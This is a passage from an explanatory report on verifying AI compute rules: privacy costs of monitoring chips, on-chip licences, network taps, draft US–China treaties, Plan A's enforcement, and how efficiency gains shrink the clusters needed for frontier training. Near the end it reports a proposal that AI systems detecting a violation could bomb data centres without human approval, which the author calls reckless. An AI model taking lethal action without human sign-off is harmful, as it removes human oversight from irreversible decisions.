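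The monitoring that courts are most likely to uphold therefore gives regulators the least information. Lu concedes that the less regulators learn, the less useful compute governance may be, and suggests looking for technology that lets regulators answer a question without learning anything else. Two methods already described come close to this. Content-blind readings measure things like power draw, and sealed evaluation lets only a verdict leave a closed room. How well these methods work depends on whose secrets need protecting.

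### The users' secrets

People tell chatbots about their health, their jobs and their marriages. Power readings reveal none of this, and because each chip in a large service handles many people's requests at once, the readings reveal practically nothing about any one person. Traffic volume reveals slightly more if somebody can link it to a single person, because it shows when that person was active and roughly how long the answers were.

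In sealed evaluation, a machine reads conversations, but very few people would be affected. If the verifier inspects 3,200 of the 17 billion requests that a large fleet might answer in a day, each request has about a 1 in 5 million chance of inspection. Someone who sent 20 requests a day would have about a 1 in 700 chance of having any inspected in a year.

The larger risk to users comes from storing their requests. The operator doesn't know which requests the verifier will pick, so it has to keep all of them until the verifier has chosen. Meanwhile, a hacker could steal them or a court could order the operator to produce them. If the verifier chooses within a day, the operator can then delete the rest, which is far better for privacy than keeping a year's worth. The inspector will also sometimes report a violation by mistake, and someone may then have to read the conversation to check the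 report.

### The developers' secrets

Developers have more to fear from power readings. A competitor who saw how power use changed during a training run could learn when the run began, how often it broke down and when it finished, and could guess the size of the model. Some leakage is unavoidable, because a classifier can recognise training only if the readings contain information about the work.

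The verifier can at least avoid collecting more detail than it needs. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, for example, stayed nearly as accurate with far fewer readings. The verifier could also run the classifier in the sealed room and release only its conclusion, so that nobody outside sees the readings.

The sealed room would have to hold a developer's weights and code, next to computers that belong to the verifier. A dishonest verifier could leak secrets only as fast as the room's outputs can carry them. If it hid 1,000 bits a day in its verdicts, leaking the two-terabyte file of a trillion-weight model (1.6 × 10^13 bits) would take about 44 million years. But a page of notes about a new training method is only about 16,000 bits, and would take 16 days. Limiting the room's output therefore protects weights extremely well, but ideas much less well. For this reason, designers of such rooms want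 messages with fixed content and timing, which leave almost no space for hidden information.

### The state's secrets

Governments use AI chips for intelligence and military work, and even how busy the chips are can be secret. If another country could watch the power draw of a military data centre, a sudden rise might warn it that something was about to happen. Averaging the readings over a day would hide this, but it would also hide the regular rise and fall in power that indicates training. A sealed room could again help, by keeping the detailed readings inside and releasing only the result of the check.

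Monitoring equipment designed by a rival country could contain a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotage, and a government would probably worry about this more than about anything in the verdicts. It could ask for its military sites to be exempt, but it could then move a forbidden training run to one of them. These problems are much smaller when a government monitors its own country's companies, because the verifier isn't a foreign power.

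### Chips, uranium and electricity

Supporters of strict limits on AI chips often compare them to the controls on uranium. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, an essay by a writer using the name thedavidsj, rejects the comparison. The author helped to advise the US government on its chip export controls and accepts that AI could be catastrophic. The essay's argument runs as follows:

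1. Large amounts of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity.
2. A government can therefore make sure that uranium goes only to power stations, and needn't watch what people do with the electricity.
3. AI chips are themselves a general-purpose technology, with countless legitimate uses.
4. No known technology picks out only the very risky uses while leaving nearly everyone else's privacy intact. The author says that months of searching for one failed.
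5. Strict control of chips would therefore intrude on everybody, and whoever ran it would have enough power to create a permanent dictatorship.

Nuclear control is less simple than the second step suggests, because the centrifuges that enrich uranium for a power station can also enrich it for a bomb if the operator keeps running the uranium through them. Inspectors therefore have to monitor how a plant is used, as well as count its centrifuges. Their one great advantage is that they can take a sample of the uranium and measure how enriched it is. A finished computation leaves nothing comparable behind unless the operator has kept records.

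The fourth step is the most important, and whether it is right depends on the rule. For a limit on large training runs, it now looks too pessimistic. Classifiers can often distinguish training from inference without access to the data being processed, and a verifier can ignore anyone with too little compute for such a run. All the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 could have carried out only about 2,000 runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year, so at most about 2,000 organisations could have done one. Nobody would need to monitor people who use chatbots, just as nobody needs to monitor people who use electricity from a nuclear power station.

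But a large training run isn't the same as a dangerous use. Power readings can't show whether someone is using a model to design a weapon. To stop that, a person or a program has to read what people ask the model. This check applies to everyone's conversations, even if sampling and sealed rooms make it less intrusive. For rules of this kind, the essay still seems right.

### Chips and controlled medicines

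In July 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, defended Plan A against the charge of surveillance. Plan A is a proposal by the AI Futures Project for the United States and China to limit AI development together. Chip factories, chip buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and owners would need permission to resell their chips. Data centres that train AI would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and someone would have to be able to prove that the data centres were running the code they claimed.

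Alexander compares this to the American rules on controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug makers and pharmacies also have to register, accept inspections and guard their stock against theft. Yet a month's supply of Xanax costs about $14, and few people would say these rules have created a police state. Chips should be easier to regulate because fewer companies make them. He guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the middle to about the 95th percentile of American industries in how annoying their regulation is.

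This is a good answer to the claim that registration and inspection are inherently tyrannical. It also closely resembles chip restrictions, since both systems track a physical product from the factory to a registered holder.

The comparison with controlled medicines is less reassuring about privacy. Alexander notes that pharmacies have to enter each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can search, so the rules record something quite personal about ordinary people. He also concedes that the rules cause a lot of trouble for doctors and patients, including missed prescriptions and occasional severe shortages. A chip registry would be better for privacy because its entries would be about companies. A log of what every tenant runs would be more like the pharmacy database, and a log of what every user asks would be far worse.

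Alexander's other argument is that much of the surveillance people fear already exists. Banks check their customers and report suspicious payments. OpenAI monitors conversations with ChatGPT, and about a dozen of its employees reportedly debated whether to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada. The company decided not to. Plan A would bar consumer AI services from keeping conversations, so in this respect it would protect privacy better than the present system.

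Existing monitoring shows that inspecting conversations is practical, but not whether a government should be able to require it. OpenAI chose to monitor its users, and American courts treat a company's own search very differently from one the government has ordered. A policy of not keeping conversations would also make sampled checks harder, so combining the two would require at least a short delay before deletion.

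### Control without surveillance

The risk of dictatorship that the essay raises would exist even if nobody monitored how chips were used. Under Plan A, chips would eventually contain software that let either the United States or China stop them at any time. Either government could use it to shut down a hospital's AI system or a political opponent's data centre without knowing what was running there.

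Alexander replies that the alternative may be worse, because if nobody intervenes, one company or one government could control the most powerful AI. Plan A aims to prevent this by spreading computing power among several countries and making developers publish their research. He is less confident than the plan's designers that it would work. He worries that a government might adopt the parts that concentrate power, such as a ban on training new models whose weights anyone can download, without the parts that spread it.

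The power an off-switch gives officials seems a more serious objection to strict compute governance than the loss of privacy, and better monitoring technology does little to limit that power. Encryption and sealed rooms can limit what officials learn about the work on a chip, but to restrain their use of the switch, a country needs courts that can overrule them or a design in which no single government can use it alone.

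## What it would take to build a monitoring system

A monitoring system that neither government controls alone needs access to data centres, equipment both sides trust, staff, money and an agreed response to breaches. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, finds that countries can't yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after "five years of serious effort".

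Harack and colleagues deliberately made the problem hard, with four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors can't ignore small sites.
- Algorithms may improve quickly.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- A treaty may have to regulate even that secret work in detail.

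A system designed for all four assumptions should also work if some of them turn out to be wrong. The five-year estimate is generous in assuming a serious effort. The five years start when governments commit to the work, so the estimate doesn't give a completion date.

Engineers would need to build simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware and install it in data centres. Countries would also need to set up a data centre that both sides had inspected, where computers could check secret records without revealing them, much like the sealed room described earlier. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years, countries could verify rules on AI weapons only to a limited extent, because the weapons move around and armies don't want rivals to examine them.

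### Getting into the buildings

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods by how much cooperation they need. A country can use some of them alone, while others require the rival to let inspectors in or agree on special hardware. Harack and colleagues think the methods a country can use alone, such as satellite images and spying, reveal little about what chips are computing, so a country that wants to monitor use first needs its rival to grant access.

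Inspectors could begin without new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that they count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. This would verify possession but not use, though inspectors would need the same access to install anything that monitors use.

The harder problem is the number of buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a draft treaty that would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000. The 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could, in principle, fill a million clusters of that size. The draft therefore gives countries 120 days to move all larger clusters into declared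 facilities. Inspectors might need to be able to reach each facility within 12 hours of leaving an international airport. The owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that finding fewer than 100 would be quite difficult, so the treaty would depend heavily on each country's police and sales records to find clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

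Staffing depends on how much of the monitoring is automated. As precedents, Scher and colleagues cite the US nuclear regulator, which keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. If the United States and China each kept one inspector on duty around the clock at 1,000 data centres, they would need about 10,000 inspectors in total, because covering one post day and night takes about five people. Cameras and seals could reduce that number considerably, but people would still have to respond when a camera fails or a seal breaks.

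### Adding equipment from outside

One way to build the system is to put equipment around unmodified chips, such as network taps, power probes and a sealed room for re-running work. This works with chips already in service, and neither side has to trust the other's chips. But *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls good physical security a prerequisite. Guards and inspectors have to confirm that every device is wired in correctly, because a single hidden cable around the tap would let traffic leave unrecorded.

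The equipment is cheap compared with the chips. Cankaya estimates that taps on the connections between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price. Taps on its internal traffic, which matter more for training, would cost about 0.2% to 1.5%. The 30,000 H100s in the earlier example cost about $1 billion. If the whole data centre cost $2 billion, the external taps would cost less than $200,000 and the internal taps between $4 million and $30 million. These figures exclude inspectors, the sealed room and any computing time lost to the checks.

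The first device should also be cheap to develop. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their gateway, which removes hidden messages from network traffic, to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Going from a working prototype to thousands of devices that a rival's engineers have tried and failed to break would take much more work.

Scott Alexander says in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to get ready. That seems optimistic, since Amodo Design, which is building some of it, graded most of the engineering tasks as not started or not on track.

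### Building the rule into the chip

The other way is to make the chip itself report or limit its use. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and found that the ones a treaty would need most, including meters that count a chip's operations, were the least developed. There are three main designs for such a meter.

The cheapest design uses the counters already built into chips like the H100. Engineers designed these to find faults, and anyone who controls the chip's firmware can tamper with them, so they suit a regulator dealing with cooperative companies better than a treaty between rivals. Another design puts the AI chip in a sealed case with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out. This is easier to protect, but the whole system fails if someone breaks into the second processor, and nobody has yet published how much it would slow the chip down.

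The third design, by a researcher named Petrie, spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion, or 0.5%. The blocks enforce an expiring licence, which works roughly like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer permanently builds a public key into the chip. The chip can use this key to check the licensing authority's signature, but nobody can use it to forge one.
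2. When the licence is running low, the chip generates a random number and sends it to the authority.
3. If the authority is satisfied with the owner's conduct, it signs a new licence containing that number.
4. The chip checks the signature and the number. Since the number is different each time, the owner can't reuse an old licence.
5. The new licence tops up an allowance, which falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the blocks switch off circuits that the chip can't work without.

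An expiring licence limits how much a chip can compute, but the chip uses up its allowance in the same way whether it is training a model or answering users. The regulator therefore needs other evidence to decide whether to renew the licence, such as an inspector's report or a re-run of sampled work. The licence can't replace monitoring, but it lets the regulator act on the findings.

The length of the licence matters too. If licences last 30 days, 30,000 H100s can complete just under a third of a 10^26 FLOP training run before the licences expire. Colossus 1 could complete the whole run in about ten days, so its licences would have to be much shorter. But with two-day licences, a three-day failure at the licensing authority would shut down every chip it licenses.

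### Limiting the connections between chips

A regulator could also limit how fast chips exchange data. Scher and colleagues note that training, with 2025 algorithms, needs much faster connections than inference. In ordinary training, chips exchange results every few seconds. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, that would be plenty for text, but an update to a trillion-weight model, at one byte per weight, would take about 28 hours to send.

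Limiting the bandwidth between racks could be one of the most practical restrictions, because it doesn't require new chips. An operator can remove the fast cables between racks, and an inspector can see that they are gone. However, developers are working on training methods that compress updates and send them less often, which would weaken the limit. It also wouldn't stop a cluster from generating rollouts for reinforcement learning, because that is inference and the results are mostly text, which slower connections can carry.

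### Why new chips take years to spread

According to Ansari, on-chip meters would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough. They would spread slowly because manufacturers can put them only into new chips, while the old ones keep working.

Rapid growth helps. If the computing power sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, and every chip sold from some date onwards has a meter, then the share of all computing power that has one after t years is:

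share with a meter = 1 − (1 ÷ 2.5)^t

That gives 60% after one year, 84% after two and 97% after four, ignoring chips that wear out.

Scher and colleagues argue, however, that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share. After four years, the old chips would make up less than 3% of the total, but any that still worked would be as powerful as before. Governments would have to track, scrap or alter them. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that engineers could alter them in one to two years if someone was already tracking them.

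| Step | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start inspecting declared data centres | Immediately, given access | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Gather clusters into declared sites | 120 days (a deadline) | Scher and colleagues |
| Get outside monitoring equipment ready | 1 to 2 years | Astral Codex Ten |
| Develop secure on-chip mechanisms | 18 months to 4 years, or 2 to 5 years | Ansari; Scher and colleagues |
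| Spread them through new chips | Another 4 years | Ansari |
| Verify rules on data centre work | 5 years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

Both estimates for developing on-chip mechanisms come from a 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, so they aren't independent. More than a year after the report came out, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and counted their two to five years from then. If the estimates are right, widespread on-chip metering would take roughly six to eight years from the start of serious work. Outside equipment looks considerably faster, and a government that wants on-chip meters later would still need it in the meantime.

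### Whose chip and whose off-switch

The distrust between rivals described earlier is also a problem for on-chip meters. *If you can't trust then verify* argues that each side will trust only its own chips. An American meter might have a second, secret key that only the US government knows, and a Chinese one might undercount compute use.

Ansari thinks the standard for such hardware should be that tampering leaves visible traces, as with the IAEA's seals, because making tampering impossible is too much to ask. This seems reasonable when the concern is an owner who opens the chip after buying it. It helps much less if the manufacturer builds in the weakness, because there may be no broken seal to find. According to the same essay that raises doubts about shared chips, rivals can agree to physical inspection. This is another reason to start with outside equipment.

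Nvidia objects to off-switches of any kind. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that a hardware kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and cited the failure of the Clipper Chip. Nvidia had a commercial reason to say this, because China's internet regulator had summoned the company days earlier over alleged back doors in its H20 chip.

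A switch that obeys a remote command is risky because one stolen key could shut down every chip that recognises it. An expiring licence reduces this risk. Somebody who steals the licensing key can keep forbidden chips running but can't use the key to stop anyone else's. An attacker could still stop chips by blocking renewals until the licences run out.

### A treaty that stops large training runs

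The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft shows what a strict treaty would ask of use monitoring. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to build it safely. It divides training runs into three groups:

| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
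| Below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |

The ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, which is a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP used in this report's examples and less than the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Companies could keep running their existing models, but could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further.

For a run in the middle group, the developer would have to hand over all the code and give inspectors supervised access to the training data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would then have to approve the run in writing and check that it used only methods on an approved list. This could be a lot of work, because 30,000 H100s at 40% utilisation can do 10^22 FLOP in 14 minutes. One busy cluster of that size could produce 100 applications a day.

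For everything else, inspectors mainly have to confirm that chips are running existing models and not training new ones. The draft allows them to use people, cameras, power readings, re-runs and on-chip mechanisms, and to slow the connections between chips. If the treaty's technical staff decide that these methods can't rule out forbidden work, the operator has to switch the chips off, and inspectors make sure they stay off.

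This rule would let the treaty start before good monitoring equipment exists, because an inspector can easily check that a chip is off. But while the technology is immature, the burden falls on the people who use the chips. If the equipment took two years to arrive, a government might have to choose between closing much of its AI industry for that long and accepting checks it didn't trust.

The draft mostly leaves out the harder job of judging what people use existing models for. Scher and colleagues thought the models available in August 2025 weren't obviously capable of doing much to advance superintelligence themselves, but warned that monitoring would become harder, and perhaps impossible, as models improved. Models have improved a lot since then, so a treaty signed now would probably have to require closer monitoring of inference than the draft does.

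### A plan that lets training continue

Plan A requires more monitoring because it allows AI to keep advancing. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that sets out the plan, describes the United States and China delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. Companies would keep training models in data centres that both countries could inspect, and the two governments would gradually raise a shared limit on the models' capabilities.

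Plan A allows some large training runs, so a monitor has to distinguish approved training from forbidden training, which power readings can't do. The plan partly addresses this by making companies publish their training code and algorithms, so that outsiders can look for dangerous methods. Someone still has to verify that the chips are running the published code.

Astral Codex Ten reports that the plan's designers expect to locate 98.5% of existing chips. The other 1.5% would be 240,000 of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. An owner who gathered them all in one place could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. The designers accept this because they calculate that a hidden project of that size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

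*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, gives a lower estimate for a competent secret Chinese project, about 0.5% of the world's computing power. It also points out that monitoring has to become more accurate as the total grows. If the total is equivalent to 16 million H100s, 0.5% is 80,000. If the total were 100 times larger, limiting a hidden project to the same 80,000 would mean accounting for 99.995% of all computing power.

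Plan A's privacy protection is also limited. The plan's ban on keeping consumers' conversations would apply in full to at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, according to the critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. That is about 6% of what OpenAI alone was using in December 2025. A reply from the plan's side says the plan would still work if the ban fully covered a much larger share of compute.

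### Who decides that something is a breach

The same essay argues that Plan A is incomplete because it explains in detail how each country could see and destroy the other's chips but gives no procedure for deciding what to forbid. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they argue and threaten each other, and Xi gives in.

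The essay argues that neither government would give a rival power over its economy without knowing how they would settle such disputes. The plan's defenders reply that its designers considered adding more structure and decided against it, and that muddling through with good information would still be better than the present situation. That may be true once a deal exists, but it doesn't explain why two suspicious governments would sign one, which was the essay's main point.

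Scher and colleagues do provide procedures, but a consensus rule weakens them. The United States and China would sit on an executive council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the technical staff's decisions. A country that suspects a secret data centre can ask for a challenge inspection, with access within 24 hours and at most 20 inspections per country each year. But the council has to approve the inspection by consensus, so on this wording China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it.

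Better procedures still wouldn't guarantee honest conduct. Officials have to decide whether 500 missing chips are a clerical error or the start of a secret project, and whether a company has made a sound case that its new model is safe. They may be too close to the companies they regulate, or may not want to report a finding that embarrasses their government, and monitoring equipment can't make them act on the evidence it provides. Penalties, independent inspectors and the draft treaty's offer of asylum to whistleblowers help, but no one can verify a regulator's judgement the way they can verify a chip count.

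### Answering a breach in time

Inspectors have to be able to respond before a violation is complete. Under the draft treaty, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would take about 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so 24 hours' notice of an inspection might be soon enough. A declared cluster of 30,000 could reach that total in 23 hours. Inspectors at large sites would therefore need the power to stop a run themselves, without waiting for diplomats. If a country refuses to stop, Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and they accept limited air strikes as a last resort.

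Plan A is meant to make the threat automatic. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, chips in the American data centres would need regular encrypted "continue" messages from China, and chips in the Chinese data centres would need them from the United States. If either country cheated, the other could stop sending messages and destroy the cheating country's data centres.

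Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, doubts that a government would carry out this threat. If the United States cheats and China destroys the American data centres in response, China can expect to lose its own, along with much of the economy that by then depends on them. If China does nothing, it keeps its data centres and can join the race. The fear of retaliation, which keeps both sides from attacking in nuclear deterrence, here discourages a country from punishing a cheat.

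This problem is worse because a government that deliberated for a few days might act too late. Under Plan A, the world's total computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033. Forethought calculates that if the deal then collapsed, AI systems could improve one another about 25 times faster than they would have without the deal, perhaps within a couple of weeks.

Forethought suggests that AI systems that detect a violation could be programmed to bomb the data centres without human approval. This looks reckless given how monitoring performs today. The best power-meter test described earlier raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. At that rate, monitoring 1,000 data centres would produce one or two false alarms a day.

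*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives an estimate from one of the plan's designers that a deal like this has about a 50% chance of collapsing or seriously deteriorating within ten years. It describes this as a bigger risk than a secret project. If so, better detection would do little to reduce the larger risk.

### What exists today

Working equipment exists only on a small scale. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that records the network traffic of one rack of Nvidia H200s and re-runs some of the work. The company is also developing methods to analyse power use and to prove that a chip's memory is empty.

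Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test facility with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Such testing is probably more useful than a manufacturer's demonstration, because most of the open questions are about operators who cheat. Amodo hopes to supply the field, but its account of the field acknowledges that the equipment is unfinished.

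Governments have contributed less than the plans require. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has recommended funding research programmes at two federal agencies, setting up shared test facilities and building a fully verifiable data centre. Alexander has recommended grants to organisations working on the equipment. Inspections would need governments to act on such proposals, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty doesn't yet exist.

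The United States and China could test monitoring together before agreeing to any limits. Amodo points to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to try out their methods. Scher and colleagues' timetable similarly has the two countries testing ways to monitor chips while they negotiate the treaty.

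## How more efficient chips and algorithms change the comparison

If governments took five years to build a monitoring system, a given AI capability might need far fewer chips by the time they finished. Algorithms have recently been improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, a training run that takes 30,000 H100s today would take about four in five years. This is a crude extrapolation, since four H100s don't have enough memory to hold a trillion weights. But both chip restrictions and use monitoring rely on large training runs needing a lot of hardware, and the amount needed for a given capability falls every year.

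### Cheaper chips, better algorithms and distant sites

Chips are improving more slowly than algorithms. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites research showing that price-performance, the number of FLOP a dollar of hardware buys, doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Astral Codex Ten says the price of a FLOP now falls 30% a year, almost the same rate.

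Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given number of FLOP yields. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms. To estimate k, they used families of models that Meta had trained by the same recipe at different sizes, so that b was the same within each family. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A model with a higher b needs fewer FLOP to reach the same capability, and a year's progress reduces the FLOP by a factor of:

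e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is uncertain because k comes from only three families of four models each. Two families imply a gain of four- or fivefold a year. The third implies a 20-fold gain, which Ho and colleagues are suspicious of. Allowing for statistical error, the gain could be anything from none to 50-fold. They also had to assume that large and small runs benefit equally, because they lacked the data to test this.

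In an older forecast, CNAS predicted that better chips and algorithms together would cut the cost of training a model of a given capability about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. Multiplying the two newer rates gives 8.6-fold a year.

The third trend is decentralised training, which spreads a training run across distant sites. The largest successful decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, according to Astral Codex Ten. The main obstacle is the time it takes to send data between sites. An update to a trillion-weight model, at one byte per weight, takes about 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit line, while chips in ordinary training exchange results every few seconds. Each site would therefore have to work alone for hundreds of steps at a time or compress its updates heavily.

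The biggest developers still concentrate their chips in large data centres. The record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. So training across distant sites matters mainly for people who can't build a large data centre or don't want anyone to see it.

### Who gains from efficiency

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given capability costs less over time, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more capability, so the biggest spenders can go further. Both follow from a simple relation:

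performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Hardware turns money into FLOP (f_h), and algorithms turn FLOP into performance (f_a). An improvement in either function helps everyone who can use it.

Suppose a small company has 1,000 chips and the leading developer has 30,000. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a 30-fold difference in compute corresponds to 0.168 × ln 30, or about 0.57, roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better algorithms alone raise the small company's models by about 0.3 a year, so it reaches the leader's present level in a little under two years without buying more chips. But leading models have been gaining 0.55 a year, partly because developers also use more compute, so over the same period the gap grows from 0.57 to about 1.06.

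This example assumes that both companies have the same algorithms. Leading developers have become much more secretive about their methods, and Pilz and colleagues think advances now spread mainly through leaks, parallel discoveries and employees changing jobs. This slows the small company down. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, the small company gets the capability without having to train a model itself. The leader's advantage also shrinks once a task has been mostly solved. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget hardly improves them.

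The performance effect helps a regulator because new capabilities, including dangerous ones, usually appear first at a few very large developers. The access effect limits how long the regulator can rely on watching only those developers. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time", which in the example is just under two years.

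Some capabilities take little compute even when they are first developed. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, a millionth of 10^26. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological models could help someone design a weapon.

### The same capability on fewer chips

The table starts with the 10^26 FLOP run used throughout this report and divides its compute by six each year. Every row assumes that the run uses H100s and takes 96 days. The last column divides the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 by the number of chips in the cluster.

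| Years from now | FLOP needed | H100s needed | Power before cooling | Clusters of this size the world's chips could fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 30,000 | 38 megawatts | about 530 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,000 | 6.4 megawatts | 3,200 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 830 | 1.1 megawatts | 19,000 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 140 | 0.18 megawatts | 115,000 |

Today, outsiders can find a cluster of 30,000 chips fairly easily. A government restricting chips has to stop people from collecting that many, while a verifier monitoring use has at most about 530 clusters of that size to watch. Keeping one American and one Chinese inspector on duty around the clock at each cluster, as in the earlier example, would take 5,300 people.

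After one year, 5,000 chips are enough. Satellite images might still show the building, but it would look much like a conventional data centre. Scher and colleagues thought intelligence agencies could probably find 10,000 chips but were unsure about 1,000, and this site falls between the two. The same inspection scheme would need 32,000 people.

After two years, the cluster draws about a megawatt, which could be mistaken for an ordinary factory's consumption. Observing the site from outside no longer helps much, and the verifier has to rely on sales records and a chip registry. Full-time inspection would take 190,000 people, so governments would have to automate it or leave most sites uninspected.

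The 140 chips needed after three years fit in 18 of Nvidia's eight-chip boxes, which could stand in a back room. They cost about $4.7 million at the H100's launch price, or $1.6 million if the price of a FLOP keeps falling 30% a year. If smugglers try to move 140,000 chips a year, the median estimate for 2024, and the controls stop 99% of them, 1,400 get through. That is about a twentieth of the cluster needed today, but enough for ten of the clusters needed in three years.

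The owner of 30,000 chips can also use better algorithms to finish sooner. The run takes 16 days after one year, less than three days after two and about 11 hours after three. This doesn't affect a chip restriction, because the number of chips is the same, but it makes monitoring their use much harder. Unannounced visits every few months would almost certainly miss an 11-hour run. The best power-meter test described earlier caught 75% of the best-disguised runs within six hours and 87% within a day, so some would finish before the test detected them.

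Random checks on declared work hold up better. After three years, a run hidden among a cluster's declared work over the same 96 days makes up 1/216 of the total. By the earlier rule of thumb, the verifier then needs about 650 checks for a 95% chance of finding it, and Cankaya's example had 3,200 checks a day. Undeclared clusters are a harder problem. Monitoring use depends on a good count of the chips at least as much as restricting chips does, so both become less effective when small clusters become dangerous.

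How soon this happens depends on how fast efficiency improves. If it improves fourfold a year, the run would still need about 470 chips after three years. Ho and colleagues also estimated a ninefold yearly rate for the most efficient models, rather than the most capable ones. At that rate, 41 chips would be enough after three years.

### Leading models under 10^26 FLOP

If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as estimated, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take less than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 15 months. Some leading models are already below the American thresholds.

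On 4 December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company had used less than 10^26 FLOP to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that many had taken far less and that outsiders usually overestimate the figure. Kaplan added that a developer could stay at the frontier without any run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did not limit the pace of its research, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports.

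New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A developer that trains efficiently enough can therefore build a leading model that falls outside such laws, perhaps without intending to. McCandlish said that relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

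But "most" allows for exceptions. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for treaties that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If, as Nesov guessed, Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer algorithms have cut the compute needed to a third, a developer would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it. Our World in Data's estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also suggests that some leading models are well above 10^26.

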